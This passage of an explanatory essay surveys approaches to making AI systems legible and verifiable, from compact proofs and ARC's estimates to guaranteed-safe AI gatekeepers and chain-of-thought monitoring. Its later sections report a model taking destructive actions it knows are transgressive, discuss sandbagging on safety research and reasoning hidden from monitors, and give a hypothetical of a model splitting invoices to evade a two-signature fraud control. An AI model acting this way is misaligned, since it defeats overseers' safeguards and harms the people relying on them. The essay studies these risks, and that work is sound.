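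But finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying the matrices in full, which a shorter proof is supposed to avoid. A proof can instead measure the noise in each matrix separately and assume it combines in the most damaging way. One quick method gave a limit of 2,732. The scores for 0 and 63 are only about 440 apart, so with this limit the proof can't rule out that the model attends to the wrong number every time. A better method lowered the limit to 97, but proofs using it still guaranteed only about 30% accuracy.

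Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up from one part of a network to the next. If so, a better explanation of the main mechanism won't solve the problem.

Suppose a simplified version of the invoice model refuses an invoice if its score is above zero. The part of the network that researchers understand gives every overpriced invoice a score of 3, and 100 other parts, which they do not understand, each add or subtract 0.1.

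If each part is equally likely to add or subtract, independently of the others, the total has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1. It would cancel the score of 3 for fewer than two overpriced invoices in a thousand, and the model would refuse the rest. But a proof cannot assume independence without a reason, so it must allow for the case where all 100 parts subtract. The score then falls to 3 − 10 = −7 and the model approves the invoice, so the proof cannot guarantee that the model will refuse any overpriced invoices.

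Suppose the researchers explain some of the 100 parts and find that the explained parts cancel each other out. With 70 explained, the other 30 could still subtract 3, so the guarantee would still be empty even though the opaque part had shrunk by 70%. Explaining one more part would let them prove that the model always refuses overpriced invoices.

More layers make the problem worse. If a proof has to allow for each layer doubling the error it receives, an error bound of 0.001 grows to about 1,000 after 20 layers. The error terms in Haiku's attribution graphs would almost certainly make the bound from such a proof too loose to be useful.

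All 100 parts would almost never subtract at once by chance, but a fraudster could keep changing the wording of an invoice until enough of them did. The average-case figure of 99.8% is useful if nobody is choosing invoices to exploit the model, but a company that expects attacks needs the worst-case figure.

### Work since 2024

Gross and colleagues planned to study one-layer transformers next, ones that include a block of neurons and do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. They say it is an open question whether the approach will work for large models, and that the answer depends largely on whether interpretability itself works for them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites follow-up papers from 2024 and 2025 and presents compact proofs as a general way to test explanations found by other means. A program takes the network and the explanation and returns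 a worst-case limit on performance. A more accurate explanation should give a tighter limit, and a simpler explanation should give a shorter proof.

This seems a good use for compact proofs even if they never cover a whole language model, because a vague explanation can sound convincing but will not produce a strong guarantee.

### Estimates that presume independence

Gross and colleagues also suggest replacing worst-case proofs with guarantees about typical cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has been working on such a method. Its heuristic arguments, which it now usually calls mechanistic estimates, treat quantities as independent unless there is a reason to think they are related. The average of a product illustrates this:

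E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

A heuristic estimate can change with each new argument, unlike a proof, which remains true whatever anyone discovers later. For example, if X and Y each average 0.5, the first estimate of E[XY] is 0.25. If someone then points out that X and Y tend to rise together, with a covariance of 0.1, the estimate becomes 0.35.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of what this could achieve. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating that by testing the whole system at random would take about 10^18 trials, but estimating the three conditions separately would take only about three million. Without any information about how the conditions are related, a proof could guarantee only that the probability is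 at most one in a million, because all three might always occur together.

ARC judges its estimates by comparing them with random sampling. If someone runs a network on N random inputs and averages the results, the expected squared error is

Var / N,

where Var is the variance of the network's output. ARC conjectures that, with a suitable explanation of the network, a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well for the same amount of computing. It calls this the matching sampling principle. It hopes to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

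The estimate has to follow from the structure of the network. Suppose the explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on the first hundred inputs tried. Sampling would put the average close to 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only those hundred inputs as 1 and keep the estimate of 0 for the rest, because the explanation gives no structural reason to expect the same output from them.

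ARC does not require people to understand the explanation. An algorithm would use it, so it could be as long as the list of the network's weights and just as hard to read. ARC also thinks the algorithm need not be able to verify the explanation, provided a reliable procedure built it up alongside the network's training. Anyone relying on the estimate would then have to include that procedure in the trusted base. The company might learn from such an estimate how often the model fails, but the estimate is not a certificate and would not give the clerk a legible trace.

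### What ARC has achieved

ARC's strongest published results concern untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are made of layers of neurons without attention. Most of its tests used layers 256 neurons wide. With four hidden layers, such a network has about 330,000 weights.

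Cumulant propagation starts from a statistical description of all the inputs and works out how each layer changes that description, without running any input through the network. The description consists of cumulants, which include the average of each neuron's activation, the covariance of each pair, and higher-order cumulants that describe relationships among three or more neurons. The method keeps cumulants up to a chosen order and ignores most of the rest, which amounts to assuming that there are no more complicated relationships. Keeping more cumulants takes more computation but usually makes the estimate more accurate.

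With two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four layers, they were 10 to 100 times better. With eight, they did worse than sampling when they kept cumulants up to the fourth order. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of layers and under some technical conditions, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width. But they do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks.

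The method was particularly good at estimating rare events. With the same compute, sampling could run 5,695 inputs, which would usually miss an event with a probability of two in a million. Cumulant propagation estimated probabilities of about that size with a typical error of less than 30%. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) illustrates why this matters for safety with a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests before then might never trigger the bad behaviour, but it would become common once the date arrived.

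Such results are much harder to get for trained networks. The presumption of independence suits random weights, but training arranges weights to work together. Wu and colleagues suggest dividing a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, but have not yet worked out how. They did use their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, though this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. Hilton describes earlier experiments on language models with one to four layers, in which the method based on ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights, only one of them trained, but had not fully solved that case.

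ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, shows how difficult even tiny trained networks can be. It is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 weights each. One family is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Numbers in the list | Weights | Model's accuracy | ARC's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | Full explanation, with an estimate far cheaper than sampling |
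| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full explanation, with an estimate about as efficient as sampling |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial explanation, with no adequate estimate |

In the smallest model, the researchers could check each region of possible inputs separately. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so this was not practical for the model with 432 weights. In that model, they identified roughly what five of the 16 neurons compute, such as the largest number so far, but most of the others had too many connections to separate out. They did not work out how the errors in their approximations combine. ARC says matching sampling on this model would be a major research breakthrough.

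The transformers that find the largest number have about 19 times as many weights as the AlgZoo model, but Gross and colleagues could prove something useful about them. This is partly because those transformers do a simple calculation in one layer, whereas the AlgZoo model reuses its weights for each number in the list, which gives errors more chances to build up. ARC also set itself a stricter test. A proof that a 99.9% accurate model is at least 95.3% accurate is valid, but a fairly small random sample would give a much closer estimate.

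Language models raise a further problem, because their accuracy depends on facts about the world as well as on calculation. No analysis of a network's arithmetic could show that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". One commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, hopes that the explanation could take such facts as given to the same extent that the model has learned to.

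ARC has continued to work on the random case, and its website announces a public contest to improve its estimates for random MLPs. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the organisation in 2026, says ARC is making two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. For now, he says, the only way to learn how often GPT-5.6 solves a given kind of mathematics problem is to run it and count. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

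## Building systems with a smaller opaque part

ARC and Gross et al. both start with a trained network and try to explain it. A developer could instead choose a design that leaves less to explain, or one in which less depends on the explanation. There are four main options.

| Design | What stays opaque | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Many small model calls joined by readable code | The inside of each call | People have to divide the task into parts, and errors build up from call to call |
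| Networks trained to be interpretable | How the network recognises its concepts, or the parts nobody has studied | More computing for the same ability |
| Networks converted into programs | Nothing, if the conversion succeeds | So far it works only on tiny networks |
| An opaque network whose proposals must pass a check | The whole network | Somebody has to model the world and define harm |

### Conjecture's rule about Magic

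In February 2023, a few months before Leahy's interview, Conjecture proposed a system that could produce his causal trace. Conjecture's post uses "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone understanding how, which includes most of machine learning and a good deal of human intuition. Conjecture accepts that useful systems will need some Magic, but says developers should use as little as possible and record where and why they use it.

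Cognitive emulation copies the steps of human reasoning, not the brain. A component may be a neural network or an ordinary program, as long as it gives the results a person's reasoning would logically give and does not "leak", meaning that nothing unaccounted for happens in the background. Conjecture compares this to the programming language Rust, which normally prevents a program from using memory in ways that could corrupt it. Programmers who need to go beyond those limits must mark the code with the keyword "unsafe", so anyone tracing a memory fault knows where to start.

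The comparison is useful but makes neural networks seem easier to check than they are. A programmer who writes an unsafe block in Rust can usually state what the block must do to keep the rest of the program sound, and a colleague can check this by reading its few lines. A call to a language model comes with no such statement and has no readable code behind it. Marking the call as Magic shows an auditor where to look but doesn't limit what the call can do.

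The surrounding code can supply some of that limit. In the invoice example, one model call could read the invoice and return the goods, the net price and the total. Ordinary code would then find the purchase order, look up the tax rate, do the sums and apply the payment rule. If the code never passes on the supplier's name, the name cannot directly affect the decision. A model biased towards a supplier could still help it by misreading a total of 1,190 as 1,180, but a clerk could discover that by looking at the invoice. The company now has only these three items to check, although the network is as opaque as before.

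Some steps can't be done in code. If the invoice lists "40 mm brackets" and the order lists "mounting hardware", code can't determine whether these are the same goods, so the program needs a second model call. The more such judgements a task requires, the more of the work happens in the opaque part.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, written in July 2023, describes a system of this kind for customers. Developers would build it from components, train language models for specific tasks and use them sparingly, and keep a person involved. The company said users would have guarantees about what the system would do and why, but it did not explain how anyone would establish them for the language models.

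The original post acknowledges that cognitive emulation is a slower path to general AI and makes a comparison with chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, needed a lot of specialised human work but was far weaker than AlphaZero, a neural network system that taught itself by playing and was, in some sense, simpler.

Errors also accumulate over long chains of calls. If a task needs 20 calls and each is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 are right only 0.98^20 ≈ 67% of the time. Checks between the calls can catch some of the errors, which is an advantage over a single large network, but someone has to write each check.

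### The roadmap and what Conjecture built

By February 2024 Conjecture had 20 people, according to Leahy (2024, *Conjecture*). It was also training its own language models, and it described cognitive emulation as something it was building on top of them. In December, Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, another of the company's founders, set out five phases of work, ending with cognitive emulation, in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (2024).

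The roadmap treats AI as a software engineering problem. It illustrates bad practice with a story about Oracle's database, which has millions of lines of code. In the story, nobody fully understands the code, so engineers run millions of tests after changing a single line. Leahy and Alfour argue that AI developers are worse off, because Oracle can at least test small parts of its code separately.

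By then there were two products, a service called tactics.dev for running programs that call language models, and CTAC (Cognitive Tactics), a programming language in which a request to a model is a basic instruction. A complete CTAC program could be one line asking for a random fluffy mammal. Leahy and Alfour took the idea partly from Ltac, the language for directing the proof assistant Coq. Ltac has a "try" command that attempts a step and restores the whole proof to its earlier state if the step fails. In most languages, a programmer would have to write the code to do this by hand.

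Leahy and Alfour wanted CTAC to have similar commands for reasoning. "Reflect" would have a system examine the record of its recent steps and comment on it, and "reify" would turn such a record into a reusable program. Both were suggestions, and they called the language an early proof of concept, far from complete. Even a finished CTAC would have made only the structure around the model readable. For example, a reader can understand the line about the fluffy mammal but can't tell from it why the model picks an otter.

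The third phase concerned systems that learn. The roadmap's inspiration was Voyager, a 2023 program in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing small JavaScript programs. Voyager keeps the successful ones as "skills", and later skills can call earlier ones. It can therefore learn without any change to GPT-4's weights, and a person can read, test or delete the code it learns. Leahy and Alfour call this a crystalline learning system. They suggest that people could review each skill before it runs, monitor it while it runs, and study the record afterwards.

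Voyager's library also shows how this can go wrong. It began with sensible skills such as "craftChest" and "mineCoalOre", but later acquired "catchFiveFishSafely", "mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A good programmer would have written one mining skill with the ore, quantity and tool as parameters. Separate skills for five ores, four tools and three quantities could number 60, and an engineer who found a fault in one would have to check the other 59. The library as a whole would be illegible even though each file was still legible. Leahy and Alfour regard preventing this as the central problem of the phase. They proposed better type systems, debuggers that can step backwards, and measures of code complexity, and said they had built some of the debugging tools for their own use.

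Code is a poor way to store some abilities, such as a writing style, so the fourth phase dealt with the network itself. Developers commonly record a model's provenance, meaning which data went into it. Leahy and Alfour also wanted "cognitive provenance", a record of the generalisations the model had drawn from that data. A model trained on programmers' comments, for instance, might pick up some human psychology that nobody meant to teach it. They proposed teaching the model one piece of knowledge at a time, testing how it had spread, and undoing the change if the result was unwanted.

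This requires knowing what the model knew at the start, and nobody knows that for an ordinary pretrained model. They therefore imagined an "empty language model", trained on patterns of reasoning but not on facts. The company could not afford to build one and worked on retraining existing models instead. They reported significant progress but gave no results. Separating patterns from facts may also be difficult, since knowing that "Paris" can follow "the capital of France is" involves both.

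The roadmap does not measure how much Magic any Conjecture system contained or compare one with an ordinary language model on the same task. Conjecture advertised bespoke work for selected businesses, but in March 2026, 15 months after the roadmap, Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was ending and that he was joining ControlAI. Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy* also gives 2026 as the end of his time as chief executive. Leahy and Alfour had reported a fair amount of work on the last two phases, including cognitive emulation itself, but the programme has lost its sponsor. The closure is weak evidence that cognitive emulation cannot work, since a company can close for reasons unrelated to the quality of its ideas, but the roadmap does not demonstrate that the approach works.

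### What forum readers objected to

Many readers of the 2023 post asked what Conjecture was going to do. One said that if "make non-magical, humanlike systems" were an instruction anyone could follow, little of the alignment problem would be left, and that the proposal read like a wish. Conjecture had said it was withholding technical details because other developers were racing to build powerful AI, but without those details readers had little to evaluate. The later roadmap addressed part of the complaint with a language and a platform, but it included no method for making the model calls themselves less Magical.

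Another reader pointed out that dividing a system into components does not make it interpretable, and that the builders would have to show that each design is interpretable. Voyager's later skills support this point.

Others doubted that the approach could compete. One wrote that researchers had spent decades trying to build AI from explicit, humanlike parts, and that it had not worked until they switched to Magic. Another said the project would have been attractive seven years earlier but now needed miracles to finish in time. A defender replied that a rival team had started sequencing the human genome about seven years late, using a different technique, and finished at roughly the same time. That example shows that a late project can catch up if its method is faster, but Conjecture had described its own method as slower.

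Several objections concerned limiting systems to human ability. Conjecture argued that society has long experience of building safe and useful systems out of people. A commenter answered that companies racing to build dangerous AI are also made of people. Another noted that nobody knows how far human thinking can go, since people were bad at arithmetic until somebody invented a good way of writing numbers. If so, this limit is less definite than it appears.

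The proposal also had supporters, who liked that it was different from everything else in the field. One argued that neglected ideas that will either achieve little or succeed spectacularly deserve some researchers' time. This is a fair reason to try the proposal, even for someone who shares all the doubts about whether it would work.

### Supervising the process

Conjecture acknowledged that other organisations, including Ought, had similar ideas. Ought was a nonprofit research lab that built Elicit, an assistant for searching and summarising scientific papers. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Jungwon Byun and Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, argued that developers should build AI systems from steps people understand, and supervise those steps, instead of training a system end to end on whether its results look good. They took engineering as their model. Astronomers expected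 the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its design, not because they had launched many telescopes and chosen the design that worked.

Ought also published measurements, which Conjecture's roadmap lacks. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Justin Reppert and colleagues wrote programs that divided a question about a scientific paper among several model calls. They used the record of each run to find the step that had failed, then divided or rewrote it. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% for describing the placebo in a clinical trial, from 53% to 70% for judging whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% for answering questions about language processing papers.

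These gains are large, and they show that a readable structure can improve performance. But the comparison was with programs divided into fewer parts, using the language models of the time. Newer models do much more of this work in one call, so a decomposition that helped in 2023 may now add expense without improving performance. People also had to find and fix the faults for each task.

A developer can also supervise the steps within a single model's chain of thought. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers used the labels to train a second model to score each step. They trained another scoring model only on whether final answers were correct. A model then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and each scorer chose one. The scorer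 trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the scorer trained on final answers.

Process supervision in this form rewards steps that look right to a grader. It can make a trace more valid without making it more faithful, because the model may still reach its answer some other way. In Ought's programs, later steps receive only what earlier steps pass on, so the recorded intermediate results must be the ones used, although why the model produced each result remains unknown.

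### Models that are simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for avoiding black boxes altogether. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that an explanation added to an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, and people could use the explanation instead.

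Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts used to estimate the risk that a defendant would be arrested again. It was proprietary and could draw on more than 130 factors. A learning method called CORELS searched the same kind of data for short lists of rules. The list it produced predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences, and otherwise predicts none. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS.

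Anyone can apply this rule by hand, and a defendant can object that it uses age and sex. No part of the prediction is opaque, though people may still consider the rule unfair. Rudin expected such rules to exist because, when data are noisy, many different models often predict about equally well, and a large enough collection of good models is likely to include a simple one.

Her claim that interpretability need not cost accuracy was strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and prior offences. A single word or pixel means little without its surroundings, and no short list of rules has written text nearly as well as a language model. Her argument could still persuade the invoice company, since most of its decision depends on a few numbers. The company would need a language model only to read the documents.

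### Networks with few connections

OpenAI tried to make the transformer itself easier to interpret. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron in such a network has few connections, so researchers have fewer influences to trace, and the network is less able to spread a concept across many neurons.

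The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string of text that opened with a single one. For each task, they removed as many parts of the network as they could without pushing its error above a fixed level. They replaced the output of each removed part with its average value, so it could no longer respond to the input. The remaining parts formed the circuit for that task. On average, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

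The circuit for quotation marks was small enough to describe completely. Two neurons in the first layer convert the opening mark into two signals, one indicating that a quotation mark is present and the other giving its type. In a later layer, attention uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model writes the matching closing mark. When the researchers deleted these few connections, the model could no longer do the task. This result is stronger than the attribution graphs for Haiku because the circuit consists of the model's own weights instead of those of a replacement model.

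Everything outside the studied circuits stays opaque. A model has many more than 20 behaviours, and some circuits for harder tasks were only partly understood. Sparse models also need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability, partly because graphics processors are built for dense tables of numbers. Gao told *MIT Technology Review* that the model was at most as capable as GPT-1, released in 2018. The researchers found that making the networks larger while keeping them sparse improved the trade-off between ability and simplicity, but they had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

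They suggested one use that would partly avoid this drawback. A sparse model could learn to imitate part of an existing dense one, with trained connections translating activations between them. Researchers could then change a concept in the sparse model and see whether the dense model responded as expected. But this would again raise doubt about whether a copy works the same way as the original.

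### Passing every prediction through named concepts

Another approach keeps a large opaque network but makes its output pass through a layer of labelled concepts. Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model of this type, in February 2026. It has 8 billion weights and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The model splits its internal representation into about 33,000 concepts that people defined in advance, about 100,000 that it learned during training, and a remainder that the concepts do not cover.

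The last stage is simple addition, so a user can calculate how much each concept contributed to a token:

score(token) = Σ (strength of concept × weight of concept for that token) + remainder.

Suppose an invoice model of this kind gives "approve" a score of 3.0, of which 1.6 comes from "prices match", 0.9 from "familiar supplier" and 0.5 from the remainder. The company can now see the favouritism, and could set "familiar supplier" to zero to check whether the decision changes. The clerk can also see from the remainder that a sixth of the score is unexplained, as with the residual in the audit of educational estimates.

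Guide Labs reports that more than 84% of the contribution to each token passes through the concepts. It also says that Steerling-8B performs in the range of models trained on two to seven times as much text. If so, it gives up far less ability than weight-sparse transformers do, though the leading models of 2026 are much more capable than any model in that comparison.

This approach requires a smaller sacrifice, but it also provides less transparency. The layers below the concepts are still an ordinary large network, and the sum does not show what led them to activate "prices match". The model might activate that concept for every invoice on a familiar letterhead. A concept can also carry information that its name does not suggest, which researchers call leakage. If the strength of "prices match" is 0.81 for familiar suppliers and 0.80 for unfamiliar ones, later computation could use the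 difference, and someone reading the label would not know. The 100,000 discovered concepts are even harder to rely on, because someone has to work out what each one means after training.

Each design therefore makes a different part of the computation legible. In the sparse models, a researcher can follow a whole path from input to output for a few small tasks, while in a concept model, they can read the final step for every token the model writes.

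### Turning a network into a program

Training could also be used only to find an algorithm. An engineer could extract the algorithm as ordinary code and then delete the network. Eric Michaud and colleagues tested this in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024) with a method called MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis).

MIPS works on small recurrent networks whose hidden state, the activations carried from step to step, is only a few numbers. Adding two binary numbers makes a good example. The network reads a pair of digits, a and b, starting from the right, and has to remember whether to carry a 1. After training, the hidden state may take values that look arbitrary, such as 0.37 and −2.10, but if only two clusters of values ever occur, MIPS can relabel them 0 and 1. It then runs the network on each combination of a, b and the carry c, and records what happens. There are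 only eight combinations, and they fit two formulas:

- output digit = (a + b + c) mod 2
- new carry = 1 if a + b + c ≥ 2, otherwise 0.

MIPS searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table and writes them as Python. For tasks that involve counting, it looks for hidden states that lie on a regular grid and converts them into whole numbers. The resulting program can be more reliable than the network, because exact states don't accumulate rounding errors over a long input.

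Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 tasks that a recurrent network could learn, and it solved 32. GPT-4 solved 30 when asked to write programs for the same tasks. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not, so together they solved 43 of the 62. The comparison is now dated, since current models write far better code than GPT-4. MIPS is still notable because it obtained its programs from the networks' weights, without using human-written code as a guide.

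A successful conversion leaves nothing opaque in the finished program, which an engineer could then prove correct. But the method depends on the hidden state being a few bits or whole numbers. A language model's activations are thousands of numbers that do not fall into a few clusters. Even if they did, the table would be impossibly large, because a state of only 100 bits has 2^100 ≈ 10^30 values.

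Other researchers restrict the network to make conversion easier. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen trained transformers in which every part reads and writes variables with a fixed list of values, so the trained network translates directly into Python. *Weights to Code* (2026) describes the later Discrete Transformer, in which attention may only move information and the other layers may only do arithmetic on it. The Discrete Transformer performs about as well as the methods based on recurrent networks and can also recover programs that use continuous quantities. These systems are successors to MIPS in method, but they handle tasks such as sorting and simple physics and have not brought the approach much closer to working on language models.

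Size may not be the only obstacle. Extraction makes a network legible when the network has learned something that a short program can express, but much of what a language model does depends on an enormous number of facts and loose associations. A faithful program for it might take up many gigabytes and be as unreadable as the weights it replaced.

### Checking what an opaque model proposes

The remaining design gives up on a legible network. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed surrounding a powerful AI system with three things. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that, according to the world model, the system's actions meet the specification. The guarantee has the form

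P(harm | policy π, world model M) ≤ ε,

where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and ε is the largest risk that people have agreed to accept.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the idea, with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper". An untrusted AI system would propose a way to run, say, an electricity network, and supply a proof that the proposal kept the risk below the agreed level. A simple program would check the proof, as Lean's kernel does for a theorem. The proposal could take effect only if the proof passed. If conditions later departed from the world model, a cruder but well-understood controller would take over. AI systems would help write the world model, and human experts would review it.

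The gatekeeper can check a proposal without a record of how the system produced it, so the system can use any amount of unwritten reasoning. But experts must build a world model for each field, and the gatekeeper will reject some good proposals because no one can prove them safe. Nobody can use the method for an assistant that answers arbitrary questions unless someone first defines a harmful answer mathematically.

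Andrew Dickson set out the main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, so it covers only the model of the world it assumes. Engineers can model a computer chip closely, but nobody has a model of human biology good enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless, or one of society good enough to prove that a speech is harmless. A proof would also need accurate data about the starting conditions, and gathering that data may be as hard as writing the model.

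Suppose a power network fails only if two generators break down on the same day, and the world model gives each a 1% chance, independently of the other. The certified risk is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If the real chance for each is 2%, the risk is 4 in 10,000. If the chance for each is 1% but one storm can disable both, the risk could be as high as 1 in 100. The proof is valid in every case, and the checker cannot detect these errors in the world model.

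Supporters of the programme reply that they do not need a perfect model, only a cautious one. The verifier can require the guarantee to hold for every world model in a set 𝓜 of plausible ones:

P(harm | π, M) ≤ ε for all M in 𝓜.

If the set includes models in which storms disable both generators, the proof has to cover those storms, and the proposal may need a third generator at another site. Engineers already certify bridges and aircraft this way. They use assumptions about loads and weather that they know are approximate, and they add a margin for error. The backup controller gives further protection when measurements no longer fit any model in the set.

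The reply is convincing for power networks and other machines whose physics people understand. It is less convincing where an opponent is looking for whatever the set leaves out, or where nobody would notice an error until it caused a disaster. A larger set is more cautious but lets fewer proposals pass, and a set broad enough to include everything that might happen would let none pass. Dickson's objection therefore doesn't undermine the programme as engineering for particular fields, but it is a strong argument against hopes of a general guarantee about AI.

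Dalrymple and colleagues' framework could use the other designs. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote both *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and the MIPS paper, had earlier suggested with Steve Omohundro that developers use neural networks to discover algorithms, extract them as programs, and deploy only those that come with a proof. The invoice company could use a much simpler gatekeeper that refuses every payment whose price does not match the order, whatever the model recommends. The familiar supplier could then no longer overcharge, but the model would still favour it, and invoices from honest but unfamiliar suppliers would still be held up.

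## Whether a smaller opaque part makes a system safer

If the invoice company moves the tax lookup and the sums into ordinary code, fewer mistakes can hide inside the model. People who want to shrink the opaque part of much more powerful systems are usually hoping for more than this. They argue that a system that can't think at length in secret can't do great harm in secret. The argument goes like this:

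1. Serious harm by an AI system takes extended reasoning.
2. A small enough opaque part cannot do that reasoning alone.
3. The reasoning must therefore appear in the trace.
4. A checker will recognise it there.
5. Somebody can then stop the harm.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* makes this argument for transformers. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, turns it into a plan for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer first shows that the model cannot cause the catastrophe without written reasoning, then shows that a monitor would catch that reasoning if the model wrote it. The case still holds if the text includes irrelevant reasoning or omits some of what the model computes, as long as the model can't work out the dangerous act without writing out its reasoning.

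Developers already rely on this argument. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 assessment first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail without it.

### Harm without a long plan

In July 2025, officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps on fraud and theft charges from North Dakota after AI linked her to a bank fraud case. Vagle recounts in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that she stayed in jail until 24 December, when a judge dismissed the charges. She lost five months because officials acted on a wrong match from a system that had not planned anything.

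Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that it concerns catastrophes an AI system causes on purpose, and that people could have caught this error by checking. But that means the argument does not cover much of the harm AI does now. A grounded trace might still have helped Lipps by showing the police how little evidence they had.

Harm that a system does knowingly can also be quick. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware these actions are transgressive. Such an action can be as short as a single command that deletes a database. Sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, can be just as simple. A model could hold back safety research just by doing slightly worse work, and Anthropic accepts that subtle sandbagging may not need much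 sequential reasoning.

thezvi also objects to limiting the question to intended harm. He considers most of the damage in the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in incidental, including damage to OpenAI's training pipeline. A system that does harm as a side effect has no harmful plan to write down.

Even when a harm needs a long plan, the model may not have to devise it, because a user can put the plan in the prompt or the model may have learned it in training. But a ready-made plan is unlikely to be enough for the most serious harms, because the model would have to adapt when a step failed. The premise therefore seems right for an important class of harms but not as a general rule. Schulz accepts this limit and says that any route to catastrophe without monitorable reasoning needs its own safety case.

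### What the opaque part can do alone

A developer can test what dangerous tasks a model can do without written reasoning by running dangerous-capability tests with that reasoning blocked. Schulz warns that such tests overstate this ability if the model reasons in its reply instead, and understate it if the model deliberately underperforms. They can also understate it because blocking the reasoning removes tokens that give the model extra computing time, even when those tokens are meaningless.

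In its 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that filler text such as "1 2 3" helped the model to a limited extent. Anthropic thinks reasoning done during filler text poses much less risk than ordinary reasoning, because the model's extra passes over the filler run almost entirely in parallel and cannot build on one another. Paraphrasing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems did not hurt its performance, so the wording did not contain a hidden code that helped solve them.

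Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning is complete. But if a topic is missing from the text, it expects that the model has not done sophisticated sequential reasoning about it beyond what fits in a single pass. This claim is much easier to defend than the claim that models disclose everything. However, the evidence comes from tests on mathematics and code, and Anthropic says it has no broad assessment of which dangerous tasks its models can do without writing out their reasoning. Developers also have to repeat the tests for each new model, because models are quickly getting better at this silent reasoning.

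A small opaque part can also determine the most important decision. Suppose a model compares two suppliers' bids in detail and correctly finds them about equal. Choosing between them takes no further reasoning, so a hidden preference can determine the choice without appearing in the trace. This can happen even when the trace contains all the extended reasoning and every line is true and contributed to the comparison.

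### Sound reasoning towards a bad goal

Suppose the company requires a second signature on payments over 10,000 and asks a model to get suppliers paid faster. The model writes that an invoice for 18,000 needs a second signature, that second signatures take about a week, and that two invoices of 9,000 each would need none. It concludes that it should ask the supplier to split the bill.

Every step in the trace is valid and every premise is grounded. The trace may also be faithful, complete and easy to read. A program that checks the logic will accept it, even though the plan defeats the company's two-signature safeguard against fraud. An auditor who knows why the company requires two signatures would object immediately.

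A readable trace is very useful here, but only if the checker judges the aim as well as the steps. To judge the aim, the checker needs an account of what the company wants, which is as hard to write down as the specification for a formal proof.

### Traces too long to read

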